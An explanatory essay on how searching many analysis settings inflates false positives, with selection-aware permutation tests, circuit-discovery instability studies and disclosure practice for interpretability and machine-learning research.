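# Choosing one analysis among many: researcher degrees of freedom and selection-aware null distributions in interpretability and machine learning

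## How choosing the best result creates false findings

Researcher degrees of freedom are the choices in collecting, processing, analysing and reporting data that a researcher could defensibly have made differently. Someone who studies reaction times has to decide which responses were too fast to count. Someone who studies a neural network has to decide which layer to look at, how to scale its activations and which score to report. False findings can arise when a researcher tries many reasonable combinations of these choices, keeps the one with the strongest result, and then judges that result as if it were the only one she had tried. Noise alone will make some combination look good, and the best one will look better as she tries more.

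Psychologists did much of the work on this problem after 2011. More recently, researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained neural networks, have begun to apply that work to their own research.

### An invented probe with 48 settings

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model represents some yes/no concept, such as whether a sentence describes a past event. The model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from those numbers. The researcher trains the probe on labelled examples and tests it on examples held out from training. If the probe does better than guessing, the activations carry some information about the concept, though the model may not use it.

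She tries the probe at 12 layers, with four preprocessing options at each layer. The options are to leave the activations unchanged, centre them by subtracting each coordinate's average, standardise them by also dividing by each coordinate's spread, or remove the top principal components, which are the few directions along which the activations vary most. Each combination of a layer and a preprocessing option is an analysis setting, and the sweep is the full set of 12 × 4 = 48 settings.

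She has 200 held-out inputs, half yes and half no, so guessing scores 0.50. The median setting scores 0.54 and the best scores 0.60. She found the best setting by comparing scores on those same 200 inputs, and she would like to publish the 0.60.

### From a score to a p-value

A score of 0.60 means 120 right answers out of 200. Coin flips would give 100 on average, with a standard deviation of about 7, so 120 is 2.8 standard deviations above that average. Judging how surprising this is requires a null distribution, the distribution of scores when the effect under study is absent. The p-value is the probability, under that distribution, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

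A permutation test builds the null distribution out of the data. The researcher shuffles the yes/no labels, which breaks any link between activations and concept while leaving everything else alone, then refits the probe and records its score. She does this many times. Ojala and Garriga (2010), in *Permutation Tests for Studying Classifier Performance*, describe label shuffling as a test of whether a classifier has found real class structure in the data. With $m$ shuffles, of which $b$ score at least as high as the real labels did, the p-value is

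$$p = \frac{1 + b}{m + 1}.$$

The extra 1s matter because, if the concept is absent, the real labelling is one more arrangement alongside the $m$ shuffled ones, and its score is equally likely to take any of the $m+1$ ranks. The chance that $b$ or fewer shuffles match or beat it is therefore $(b+1)/(m+1)$. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions and proof, and points out that adding the 1s is equivalent to counting the unshuffled data as one of the permutations.

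Many people use $b/m$ instead. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show that this raises the false-positive rate. With 20 shuffles and a 5% threshold, their expression gives a true rate of 2/21, or 9.5%. The problem is worse with many tests. If a geneticist tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each and no gene has any effect, about 30 genes will get a p-value of zero, and any correction that multiplies p-values will leave those at zero.

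Suppose the probe researcher runs 999 shuffles at her winning setting and 2 of them reach 0.60. Then p = (2 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.003. This p-value comes from a fixed-pipeline null, a null distribution computed for the winning setting alone, and it would be correct if she had chosen that setting before seeing any scores. But she ran 48 settings and took the best, so she needs a selection-aware null, computed by running all 48 settings on every shuffled dataset and taking the best score each time.

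### What the search does to the error rate

A test at the 5% level gives a false positive one time in twenty when nothing is there. If a researcher runs $K$ independent tests, the chance that all of them avoid a false positive is $0.95^K$, so the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^K.$$

For 8 tests that is 34%. For 48 it is 91%.

Choosing the best result also raises the score expected by chance. The best of 48 independent coin-flipping probes, each scored on 200 inputs, averages about 0.58. If her settings were independent, 0.60 should therefore be compared with 0.58 rather than 0.50, and the probability of a best score of at least 0.60 by chance would be $1 - 0.997^{48}$, or about 13%.

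They are not independent, of course. Neighbouring layers carry much the same information, centring and standardising are close relatives, and all 48 settings face the same 200 inputs. Correlated settings behave like a smaller number of separate tries, so the honest figure should lie somewhere between 0.003 and 0.13. That is an annoyingly wide range, with a convincing result at one end and an unremarkable one at the other. (The average number of false positives stays at 5% of 48, or 2.4 per sweep, whatever the correlation. Correlation bunches them, so that more sweeps have none and a few have a great many.)

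Correlation between settings also makes the median hard to interpret. If there were no real effect, a median of 0.54 would be almost impossible with independent settings. But when the settings are strongly correlated, a lucky sample of 200 inputs can raise all the scores together, and a single score of 0.54 is only about one standard deviation above chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) runs such a sweep on a network with nothing to find, a BERT language model with random weights and no training. It passes 300 film-review sentences through the network and correlates each principal component at each layer with whether the review was positive. Some of the layer-and-component pairs reach p < 0.05. The paper deliberately omits any correction for multiple comparisons and predicts that these weak correlations would not survive one. Its title refers to a 2009 neuroscience demonstration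 in which a standard analysis, also without this correction, found "responses" to photographs of people in a dead salmon's brain.

### Four small liberties

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, coined the term "researcher degrees of freedom" and used simulations to estimate how often they produce false positives. They generated 15,000 random samples with no true effect, with 20 observations in each of two conditions in the basic design. They analysed each sample in several ways that a psychologist might choose, and counted a false positive whenever at least one analysis was significant.

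| What the researcher is free to choose | False positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|
| Which of two outcome measures to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 observations per condition when the first test fails | 7.7% |
| Whether to control for gender or its interaction with the treatment | 11.7% |
| Whether to drop one of three conditions | 12.6% |
| The choices of measure and sample size together | 14.4% |
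| Those two plus gender | 30.9% |
| All four | 60.7% |

The 9.5% in the top row comes from three tests. The rate would be 14% if the tests were independent, but it is lower because the two outcome measures correlate at 0.5 and the third test uses their average. Even so, combining four ordinary liberties in the analysis makes a false finding more likely than not.

"False-Positive Psychology" also reports an experiment that produced a false finding with real participants. According to their dates of birth, students who listened to "When I'm Sixty-Four" were nearly a year and a half younger than students who heard a control song (p = 0.040). The short write-up mentions 20 students, two songs and an adjustment for father's age. The full write-up adds that there were 34 students, a third song and ten further questions, and that the researchers checked the results after roughly every ten participants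 with no stopping rule. Without the adjustment for father's age, p was 0.33.

Researchers can produce false findings this way without being dishonest. Simmons and colleagues attribute the problem to ambiguity about the right analysis and the wish for a significant result. For example, in roughly 30 articles from one journal, the cutoff for a reaction time that was "too fast" might be 100, 150, 200 or 300 milliseconds, the fastest 2.5%, or two standard deviations below the mean. Any of these is defensible, so a researcher can convince herself that whichever one gave a significant result was the right choice.

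"False-Positive Psychology" considers a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of choices, but rejects it. The paper argues that nobody can say how many choices contributed to a given finding, and that without an agreed rule for adjusting the threshold, the adjustment gives researchers another choice to make. This seems right for a psychology experiment. The argument has less force for a probe sweep that loops over 48 settings, because a log file can list them all, but it still applies to whatever the researcher decided before writing the loop.

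### One analysis can be enough

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argue that selection can be a problem even for a researcher who ran only one analysis. A test statistic computed on data $y$ with analysis choices $\phi$ can be written $T(y; \phi)$. The p-value is valid if she fixed $\phi$ in advance, but not if she ran many versions and reported the best. They think an intermediate case is common, in which she runs a single test but chooses it after seeing the data, so she is really computing $T(y; \phi(y))$. With other data she would have made other choices, which would have seemed just as natural.

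Suppose the researcher in the probe example didn't run a sweep. She plots the activations of her 200 inputs and notices that the yes and no points separate slightly at one layer after she removes the top principal components. She trains a single probe at that layer, scores it on the same inputs, and computes one p-value. With a different 200 inputs, the plot would have been different, and she might well have chosen another layer.

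Gelman and Loken take their examples from psychology. Two papers on the menstrual cycle appeared in the same journal in the same year. One compared days 6–14 with all other days, while the other compared days 7–14 with days 17–25 and excluded the remaining days. Each found a statistically significant result with its own comparison. Gelman and Loken assume that neither group searched for a comparison that gave significance. They also argue that having the hypothesis first is not an adequate defence, because one scientific hypothesis can correspond to many statistical ones. For example, the same theory could fit an effect only in men, an effect only in women, or a difference in the effect between men and women.

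"The Garden of Forking Paths" concedes that it may seem unfair to fault a paper for analyses that nobody ran. It answers that a p-value describes how often such a result would occur across hypothetical repetitions of the study, so the calculation depends on what the researcher would have done in those repetitions. Anyone who wants to use the p-value therefore has to consider those other analyses. This logic seems hard to resist, but it is weaker as evidence about the particular papers, because it rests on other analyses being plausible, and no one can observe which ones the researchers would have chosen. The paper also says that multiplicity would not be a huge problem with large effects, large samples and precise measurement.

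### The same habits in machine learning

*The worst of both worlds*, by Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, draws on hundreds of papers to compare errors in social psychology and machine learning, and finds close counterparts. Researchers in both fields choose data transformations after seeing which ones give the result they want. The implicit target is p < 0.05 in social psychology and beating the best published score in machine learning. Researchers in both fields also tend to leave out failed attempts, and machine-learning papers often omit how many models were trained before the one they highlight. Claims in both fields are hard to refute because papers leave key parts of the procedure unspecified.

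There can be many more possible settings in machine learning, since trying another one may take only a line of code. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) lists the prompt, model, decoding, retries, parsing and metric among the choices in such experiments, and notes that the options multiply.

### Tuning, exploring and selecting

Searching through many analyses is still legitimate. Simmons and colleagues want researchers to explore, provided they report the work as exploration or follow it with an exact replication. Gelman and Loken say they could never have written down their own most important hypotheses in advance. Where new data are easy to collect, they recommend a second study with a fixed plan. They cite Nosek, Spies and Motyl, who found a large, statistically significant result and repeated the study before publishing. Based on the first study's estimate, the second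 had a better than 99% chance of reaching significance (its power), but it produced p = 0.59.

In machine learning, an easier alternative to a second study is to choose on one part of the data and score on another. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) tries a probe at all 32 layers but picks the layer by cross-validation within the training data, so the choice cannot bias the evaluation scores. This is legitimate however many layers are tried. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports a larger sweep of 480 probes, from six training datasets and 80 layers. It states which score was used to pick the best probe for each dataset, so readers can see how much searching went on and how the choice was made. The six selected probes then undergo further validation.

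The researcher who tried 48 settings used the same 200 inputs to choose a setting and to score it. If she also publishes the 0.60 without mentioning the other 47 settings, she has not disclosed the selection. Mentioning them would not correct her p-value, but it would let readers discount it.

Reusing test data to choose a result inflates scores by amounts that vary considerably. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) probed networks for brain-wave recordings layer by layer and compared choosing the best layer on the test data with choosing it on separate validation data. Choosing on the test data raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of 36 comparisons, it reversed the sign of the gap between the best layer and the output layer. Some of the difference may arise because the validation data picked a layer that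 really is worse, so the 0.034 can't all be attributed to luck. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar check over 12 layers, which found an average inflation of only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task, too little to explain the paper's findings.

The best of several noisy scores tends to overstate its true value (the winner's curse), so we should expect some inflation. But both of these checks varied only the layer. The probe researcher also varied the preprocessing, and she had presumably chosen a metric and a dataset before the sweep began.

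## Finding the choices in an analysis and measuring how much they matter

The log file from the probe sweep omits choices the researcher made before she wrote the loop, such as which language model to study, which sentences to test, which word's activations to read and which score to use. She can find these choices by reading her code from the line that loads the model to the line that prints the score, and asking at each step what another competent researcher might have written instead.

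The table below lists the choices in roughly that order. Some of them come up mainly in the study of circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that a researcher proposes as the cause of a behaviour. To test a circuit, the researcher ablates everything outside it by overwriting those activations with stand-in values, then checks whether the behaviour remains.

| Choice | How it can favour a result without anyone noticing |
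|---|---|
| Model and checkpoint (a saved stage of training) | She tries several and names only the one where the effect appeared. |
| Prompts and exclusions | She rewords the sentences until the score rises, or drops "ambiguous" ones after seeing which the probe gets wrong. |
| Token position | Models read text in pieces called tokens. She tries the verb, the last token and an average over the sentence, and the paper mentions one. |
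| Layer | She scans them all, then explains why the winner was the natural place to look. |
| Normalisation and dimension reduction | This sounds like housekeeping, so few readers ask how many versions she tried. |
| Method and its hyperparameters | She tunes the method she favours and leaves its rival on default settings. |
| Ablation type | She overwrites activations with zeros, averages or values from another input, and keeps whichever flatters the circuit. |
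| Metric | Accuracy and probability difference can rank the same results differently, and she reports the one with the clearer effect. |
| Threshold | She moves the cutoff for an "important" component until the circuit looks tidy. |
| Random seed | She reruns when a result looks odd and stops when one looks right. |

### What happens when one choice changes

The list doesn't show which choices matter most, but several groups have measured this for circuits. They usually compare two circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either.

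Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, first varied the data by resampling the example prompts with replacement 100 times and searching for a circuit each time. Averaged over three models and three tasks, the Jaccard index between two of these circuits was 0.56. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

They then kept the data fixed and changed the method. In one task, the model must complete a span of years with a later year than the first. For a small Llama model, one setting gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave a circuit of 10. The settings differed in how they combined scores across examples and in what replaced the ablated activations. The two circuits share only 3 connections, yet they disagree with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of inputs. A researcher who looked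 only at that error rate could have reported either circuit. Replacing ablated activations with a separate average for each token position, instead of one overall average, raised the error from 19% to 41%.

Prompt wording can have an even larger effect on circuit structure. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, makes verbs agree with their subjects. Their sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. Méloux and colleagues found that paraphrasing had a much milder effect, with an average Jaccard index of 0.80. However, they paraphrased prompts for other tasks and averaged over whole datasets, whereas Wu and colleagues extracted a circuit for each sentence.

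Wu and colleagues also show how a metric can mislead. Suppose the input changes from "The books on the table" to "The book on the table". Let $Q_{\text{model}}$ be the resulting change in the full model's preference for a singular verb, and let $Q_{\text{circuit}}$ be the change when only the circuit can respond. The circuit's unfaithfulness is

$$U = \left|1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{model}}}\right|,$$

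so 0 is perfect. For one sentence, a circuit of 31 connections scored 0.27, and then adding more connections sent the score up to about 80. Wu and colleagues trace such extreme values to the denominator. When the full model barely responds to the change, a small absolute gap becomes an enormous ratio. This gives a researcher several excuses to improve her score. She could stop at 31 connections, drop a few "outlier" sentences, or divide the average changes instead of averaging the ratios.

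Some of these choices are hard to spot even in published code. After a search selects connections, the researcher can test those connections alone or keep every outgoing connection from any component with at least one selected connection. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that keeping the extra connections raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

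### Seven choices at once

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven choices together to see how often the conclusion changed. The EU's AI Act motivated the study because it requires providers of high-risk systems to file documentation that covers the system's general logic. A circuit could supply some of that documentation, so Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file compatible statements. Mahale pre-registered the study by putting a timestamped analysis plan in a public repository before running the main sweep.

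The model was GPT-2 small and the task was indirect object identification. Given "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom sent a message to", the model should continue with "Anna". The network has 32,491 connections that a circuit could include. Mahale took every option from a published implementation:

- seven discovery objectives, which the search uses to score connections
- seven ablation types
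- four kinds of corrupted prompt, from which five of the ablation types take their stand-in values
- four metrics for judging the circuit
- three thresholds
- two prompt variants
- five seeds, which determine the prompts in the sample

This makes 18,480 settings. One discovery objective crashed in every run because of a fault in the software library. Mahale did not fix the fault, since the library was part of what the study was testing, so 15,840 settings remained. In 8,279 of those, the threshold rule admitted no circuit. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit and therefore a claim.

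A fixed piece of code turned each circuit into a claim about where most of it lies (early, middle or late layers) and how big it is (sparse, moderate or distributed), which allows nine different claims. If $N$ settings produce a claim and $n_c$ of them produce claim $c$, the flip rate is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N - 1)}.$$

The fraction is the probability that two settings picked at random give the same claim, so $F$ is the probability that they give different ones. If three settings gave the claims "early", "early" and "late", the fraction would be 2/6 and $F$ would be 2/3, because two of the three pairs give different claims.

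Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%, with a 95% interval of 72.5% to 73.8%. The maximum possible with nine claims is about 89%, and the plan had set 20% as the threshold for instability. The most common claim, that the behaviour depends on a distributed circuit in the early layers, came from 41.1% of the settings. The second most common, that it depends on a sparse circuit in the late layers, came from 28.5%. A regulator who received both claims would have good reason to think at least one was wrong.

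Mahale proposes that a claim should be considered fit for filing only if it accounts for a large enough share of the defensible settings. No version of the claims met even the plan's most lenient threshold, 80%. The vaguest version allowed only two possible statements, and the more common one accounted for 73% of the settings.

### Which choices changed the claim

Mahale then held one choice fixed at a time, by comparing only pairs of settings that agreed on it.

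| Choice held fixed | Remaining flip rate |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation type | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Kind of corrupted prompt | 70.9% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

The choice of metric matters most, but even if analysts agreed on a metric, they would still contradict each other more often than not. Rerunning the analysis with new seeds, probably the most common robustness check, would have revealed almost nothing.

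The ranking is very different for circuit structure, which Mahale measured by the logarithm of circuit size. The combination of ablation type and corrupted prompt accounts for 78.8% of the variance in this measure, while the metric accounts for 0.7%. A regulator who standardised the ablation because it affects circuit size most would barely reduce the disagreement between the claims.

Circuit size had a larger effect on the claims than any of the seven choices. It ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and analysts don't choose it directly because it results from the threshold rule. The flip rate was only 27.5% among pairs of circuits of equal size, and 27.1% when the claim named only the layers and not the size.

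Disagreement varied widely with circuit size. All 2,692 circuits with 5,000 or more connections led to the same claim, but at each of the smaller sizes, between 34% and 58% of pairs disagreed. Researchers generally prefer small circuits because a person might be able to understand them, so the 27% average probably understates the problem for the circuits they would most like to report.

Differences in circuit size also complicate Mahale's finding that the circuits are "almost disjoint", with the median pair sharing 4% of its connections. About 18% of pairs compare a 10-connection circuit with a 10,000-connection one. Such a pair can't have a Jaccard index above 0.001, even if the large circuit contains the entire small one.

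### Why random circuits looked more stable

To get a baseline for the 73% flip rate, Mahale replaced the discovered circuits with random sets of connections of the same sizes, and repeated this 1,000 times. The random circuits had a flip rate of 67.7%, so, taken at face value, the search algorithms gave less consistent answers than choosing connections at random.

The large circuits lower the overall flip rate for random circuits. A random set of 1,000 or more connections touches all 156 components of the network, so it always leads to the same claim. About 45% of the circuits are that large, so their random counterparts agree perfectly with one another even though they contain no information about the task.

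When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the order reversed, and the discovered circuits disagreed with one another less than the random ones did (27.5% against 42.3%). At 10 connections, the figures were 45% and 73%. From 500 to 2,000 connections, the random circuits still agree more, because random sets that large nearly always lead to the same claim. Small random sets can lead to many different claims, so the results for small circuits are decent evidence that the search finds something. Other analyses that pool settings returning objects of different sizes can mislead in the same way.

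### How far to trust the 73%

The study has one author and tests one small model on one task. Mahale had registered a replication on a second model, Pythia-160m, but had not run it when the paper appeared.

Mahale also devised the code that maps circuits to claims. Moving the boundaries between sparse, moderate and distributed has little effect on the flip rate, which ranges from 70% to 77%. Dropping size from the claims lowers the rate to 57%, even with circuits of all sizes still in the comparison.

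The discarded settings are more worrying because they were spread so unevenly across the metrics. The threshold rule discarded between 63% and 78% of the settings for three of the metrics, but only 0.3% for the fourth, comprehensiveness, which measures how much of the behaviour disappears without the circuit. Comprehensiveness therefore accounts for 52% of the remaining settings instead of the planned 25%. Mahale disclosed the imbalance before registering the plan, but a more balanced set could have given a different flip rate and perhaps a different ranking of the choices.

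The measured flip rate is not necessarily a lower bound, although Mahale also calls it one because the grid leaves out some defensible methods. The rate is an average over pairs of settings, so adding settings that agreed with the most common claim would lower it. It also gives every setting equal weight, whereas real analysts would presumably cluster around a few familiar defaults and disagree less often. The 73% applies only to this grid, and two analysts picked at random from the field might disagree more or less often.

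### Different circuits, same mechanism?

Perhaps the circuits differ while the mechanism stays the same. Networks often have redundant routes for the same computation, and a search that keeps only a few connections has to pick among them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines networks small enough to list every candidate explanation and reports overwhelming evidence that the usual criteria do not single out one.

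Makou and colleagues tested the idea in larger models. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task that requires continuing a token sequence from earlier in the prompt. They kept the task the same but varied how common the tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, but the connections that appeared only in the circuits for one frequency range also improved performance on the others. A core shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model but the smallest. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two separate rules, and the tests distinguished the rules.

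A low Jaccard index isn't enough to show that two mechanisms exist. This weakens the evidence from Wu and colleagues, who mostly compared the structure of their circuits across templates. They do report one functional failure. When they used a circuit from one sentence to push the model towards plural verbs on another, the model moved towards singular verbs instead.

Mahale answers the objection with a functional measurement, recording which examples each circuit gets right. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60.3% of examples on average, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.015. Kappa measures agreement beyond what the circuits' accuracies would produce by chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Two circuits may therefore be right equally often, but knowing which examples one gets right barely helps predict which ones the other gets right.

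This rules out that the circuits are interchangeable copies, but it is weaker evidence that they represent different mechanisms. The smallest circuits were right about half the time, no better than guessing between the two names, so they may not contain a working mechanism. The largest were right about 95% of the time, and their few errors could depend on how the analyst ablated the rest of the network. Mahale borrowed the agreement measure from Makou and colleagues but did not try transferring connections between conditions, which would have been more informative.

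Still, the objection is a weaker defence of the claims than it may seem. Even if one mechanism underlies all the circuits, some analysts would report that it sits in the early layers and others in the late ones. The redundancy would explain the disagreement, but a reader with only one of the reports would still be misled about where the behaviour comes from.

### Searching for a wanted explanation

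The flip rate applies to analysts who have no preference about the answer, but an analyst who wants a particular answer needs only one setting that gives it.

In *X-Hacking*, Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest with default settings on each of 23 datasets with yes/no outcomes. They identified each model's most important feature using SHAP values, which divide a model's prediction among its input features to show how much each one contributed. They then measured how long it took to find a model at least as accurate in which that feature was no longer among the top three. A company could use such a model to argue, for example, that its decisions don't depend much on a protected characteristic.

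First they let a standard automated tool try different pipelines for an hour per dataset, optimizing only for accuracy, and then looked through the results. For about a third of the datasets, none of the more accurate models made the feature less important, while for a similar share almost all of them did. In a heart-disease dataset, some of the more accurate models reversed the apparent effect of height.

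Then they built a search that rewarded both accuracy and a low SHAP value for the target feature. It found a suitable model within an hour for 15 of the 23 datasets, and within six minutes for 14 of those. The quickest search took three seconds. In a longer experiment, they gave the search 12 hours for each of the four most important features in each dataset. For 20 of these 92 features, neither this search nor random sampling found an acceptable model.

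Simulations suggest why a search can lower the importance of some features more easily than others. If two features carry the same information, a model can rely on either one without losing accuracy, so the search can shift importance from one to the other. This is much harder to do with a feature whose information appears nowhere else.

An untuned random forest is easy to beat, and a careful reviewer might demand more. Sharma and colleagues also say they have no evidence that anyone does this in practice. A SHAP value from such a search can accurately describe the chosen model, but it becomes misleading when the analyst presents it as a fact about heart disease without mentioning the equally good models that suggest the opposite.

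### Models and prompts as measuring instruments

Social scientists increasingly use language models to label text and then run statistical tests on the labels. The choice of model and prompt affects the data before the usual analysis choices begin.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. The researchers used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts. One was that Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion from a model's labels with the one from human labels.

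When the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in 94.4% of cases. When the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination missed it in 98.1% of cases, and at least one found a significant difference in the opposite direction in 68.3%. Someone choosing among only the seven best models could still produce a false difference in 69.7% of cases and hide a true one in 68.1%.

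The 94.4% is not very surprising, because eighteen models with five prompts each make 90 combinations, and 90 independent tests at the 5% level would give at least one false positive 99% of the time. The error rate of a single combination picked at random is more informative, because it involves no search. For individual models, the false-positive rate ranged from 26% to 33%, although the tests should have limited it to about 5%. The overall risk, which averages false positives with missed and reversed effects, ranged from 31% for the best models to 50% for the smallest. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the larger ones did better, so current models may well make fewer errors. The human labels are also an imperfect standard, since a difference that isn't significant in the human labels could still be real.

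Baumann and colleagues also looked for factors that predict a wrong conclusion. Their regression explained only 15% of the variance, and prompt style accounted for less than 1% of that. This is compatible with how easily a change of prompt can produce a wanted result, because the regression measures whether a certain style, such as adding examples or more detail, makes errors rarer on average. A rewording with no such average benefit can still move the p-value for a particular hypothesis below 0.05, especially when it is already close to that threshold, where the error rate approached 70%.

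A false result found with one model may disappear with the next. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) tried 11 combinations of prompt, output format and decoding options (which control how a model picks its words) on 20 models. They used two questions where they knew no effect existed: how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and whether people ate fewer calories on the second of two ordinary days. In 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diets, a combination that produced a false effect on one model did not produce one on the next model released.

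The figure for the diets deserves some suspicion. Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect whenever a model picked the second day in at least 53% of about 100 pairs. They set this threshold low to catch small shifts, but a model choosing at random would reach it about 31% of the time. Results that came from chance alone would therefore fail to repeat about 69% of the time, close to the 72.7% they observed.

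## Reporting every setting that was tried

To compute a selection-aware null, a researcher has to rerun her whole search on every shuffled dataset, so before the test she needs a complete record of the settings she tried. If she tried 60 settings but recorded only 48, the best shuffled scores will tend to be too low and her p-value too small.

### What analysts leave out

Liu, Althoff and Heer (2019), in *Paths Explored, Paths Omitted, Paths Obscured*, investigated how researchers choose what to report. They read nine published studies along with the analysis scripts, then interviewed an author of each for 60 to 90 minutes. Five of the interviewees worked in human–computer interaction and the rest in proteomics, marine biology and geography. In the interviews, they found 52 instances where authors had left out analyses they had run.

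| Why the author left the analysis out | Instances | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| It seemed incorrect | 16 | 7 of 9 |
| Colleagues, reviewers, page limits or the need for a simple story | 16 | 7 of 9 |
| Another analysis gave a more desirable result | 15 | 7 of 9 |
| The results were similar anyway | 5 | 3 of 9 |

One author ran his tests with and without age, with and without gender, and with both, then reported the "interesting findings". Another filtered her data two ways, got a significant result from both, and kept the larger subset because it made her mechanism look more important. A third left out a Bayesian analysis that his colleagues didn't favour.

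Omissions are hardest to judge when an author left out an analysis because they thought it was wrong. Replacing a flawed method with a better one is good practice, but Liu and colleagues couldn't always tell whether an author had decided an analysis was wrong before or after seeing its result.

Nine volunteers, most of them junior, can't show how common each reason is. The count of 52 is probably too low, because the volunteers were recalling old decisions, may have left out embarrassing ones, and had scripts that didn't always preserve the history.

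Authors also overlooked many of their choices. They thought hard about which model to fit, but often hadn't noticed that they were choosing how to handle the data or which significance test to use. The alternatives that came up in the interviews allowed between 16 and over 25 million possible analyses per study, with a median of 1,632. Researchers can't reliably reconstruct their choices from memory, so it is safer to have the code log every run, including runs that crash.

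### What to disclose

A log of runs still lacks some of what a reader needs. A full disclosure covers:

- Every option of every choice, including choices the researcher never varied. Otherwise readers can't distinguish a choice she left alone from one she varied and kept quiet about.
- Settings that she abandoned or that failed. If she had tried three layers at a different word and given up, those would still have been three more chances at a high score.
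- The order of the trials, and whether early scores influenced later settings. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, consider manual tuning the least reproducible kind of search, because different people react differently to the same scores.
- The rule that picked the winner. A computer can apply "highest accuracy" to shuffled data, but not "the clearest result".
- The data on which she picked it. If these are also the data behind the published score, the score is inflated.
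- The score of every setting, so that readers can apply a different rule or leave out settings they find unreasonable.
- Choices inherited from earlier papers. Another group may have found a good token position by searching the same dataset, in which case their search is partly responsible for her score.

The last item is easy to forget because citing a precedent doesn't feel like searching. All nine authors whom Liu and colleagues studied cited earlier studies to justify decisions, and three copied a configuration from previous work.

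### The 48 settings in full

Suppose the probe researcher's draft reads "we standardised activations and probed layer 9", followed by the accuracy of 0.60. The sentence is true, but nobody could guess from it that she ran 47 other settings. A full disclosure might read:

> We studied one language model and one set of sentences, read activations at the last token, and scored probes by accuracy. We tried no alternatives. We took the token position from an earlier paper that used different sentences. We probed 12 layers with four preprocessing options each, 48 settings in total. We fixed this list before seeing any scores and ran it in a single loop. Two runs crashed for lack of memory, and we repeated them unchanged. We abandoned no settings. We picked the setting with the highest accuracy on 200 held-out inputs, and all the accuracies we report come from those same inputs.

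She would then give all the scores. These numbers are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Layer | Unchanged | Centred | Standardised | Top components removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 7 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
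| 8 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| 9 | 0.56 | 0.57 | **0.60** | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 11 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

The layers next to the best one also score well, with 0.58 at layers 8 and 10. This is only slightly more encouraging than a lone 0.60 among scores of 0.50, because scores at neighbouring layers are correlated. The first two columns are almost identical, as expected, since a probe that fits its own offset can absorb a constant shift in the activations. She therefore had fewer than four distinct preprocessing options.

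### Drawing and reading a specification curve

A grid can show results for two choices but not for six. *Specification Curve* (Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, 2015) proposed a plot that can handle more. The first step is to list the settings that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant. The second is to plot the results, and the third is to test them all jointly, which needs its own null distribution.

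The plot has two panels, as Method Atlas' *Specification curve*, an online guide, describes. The upper one shows the results sorted from smallest to largest, often with confidence intervals, and a horizontal line marks the value for no effect. The lower one is a grid with a row for each option, where a dot under each result marks the options that produced it. For the probe sweep, the two ends of the curve would look like this:

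| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | … | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Layer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | … | 7 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| Unchanged | | ● | | | … | | | | | |
| Centred | | | ● | | … | | ● | | | |
| Standardised | | | | | … | ● | | ● | ● | ● |
| Components removed | ● | | | ● | … | | | | | |

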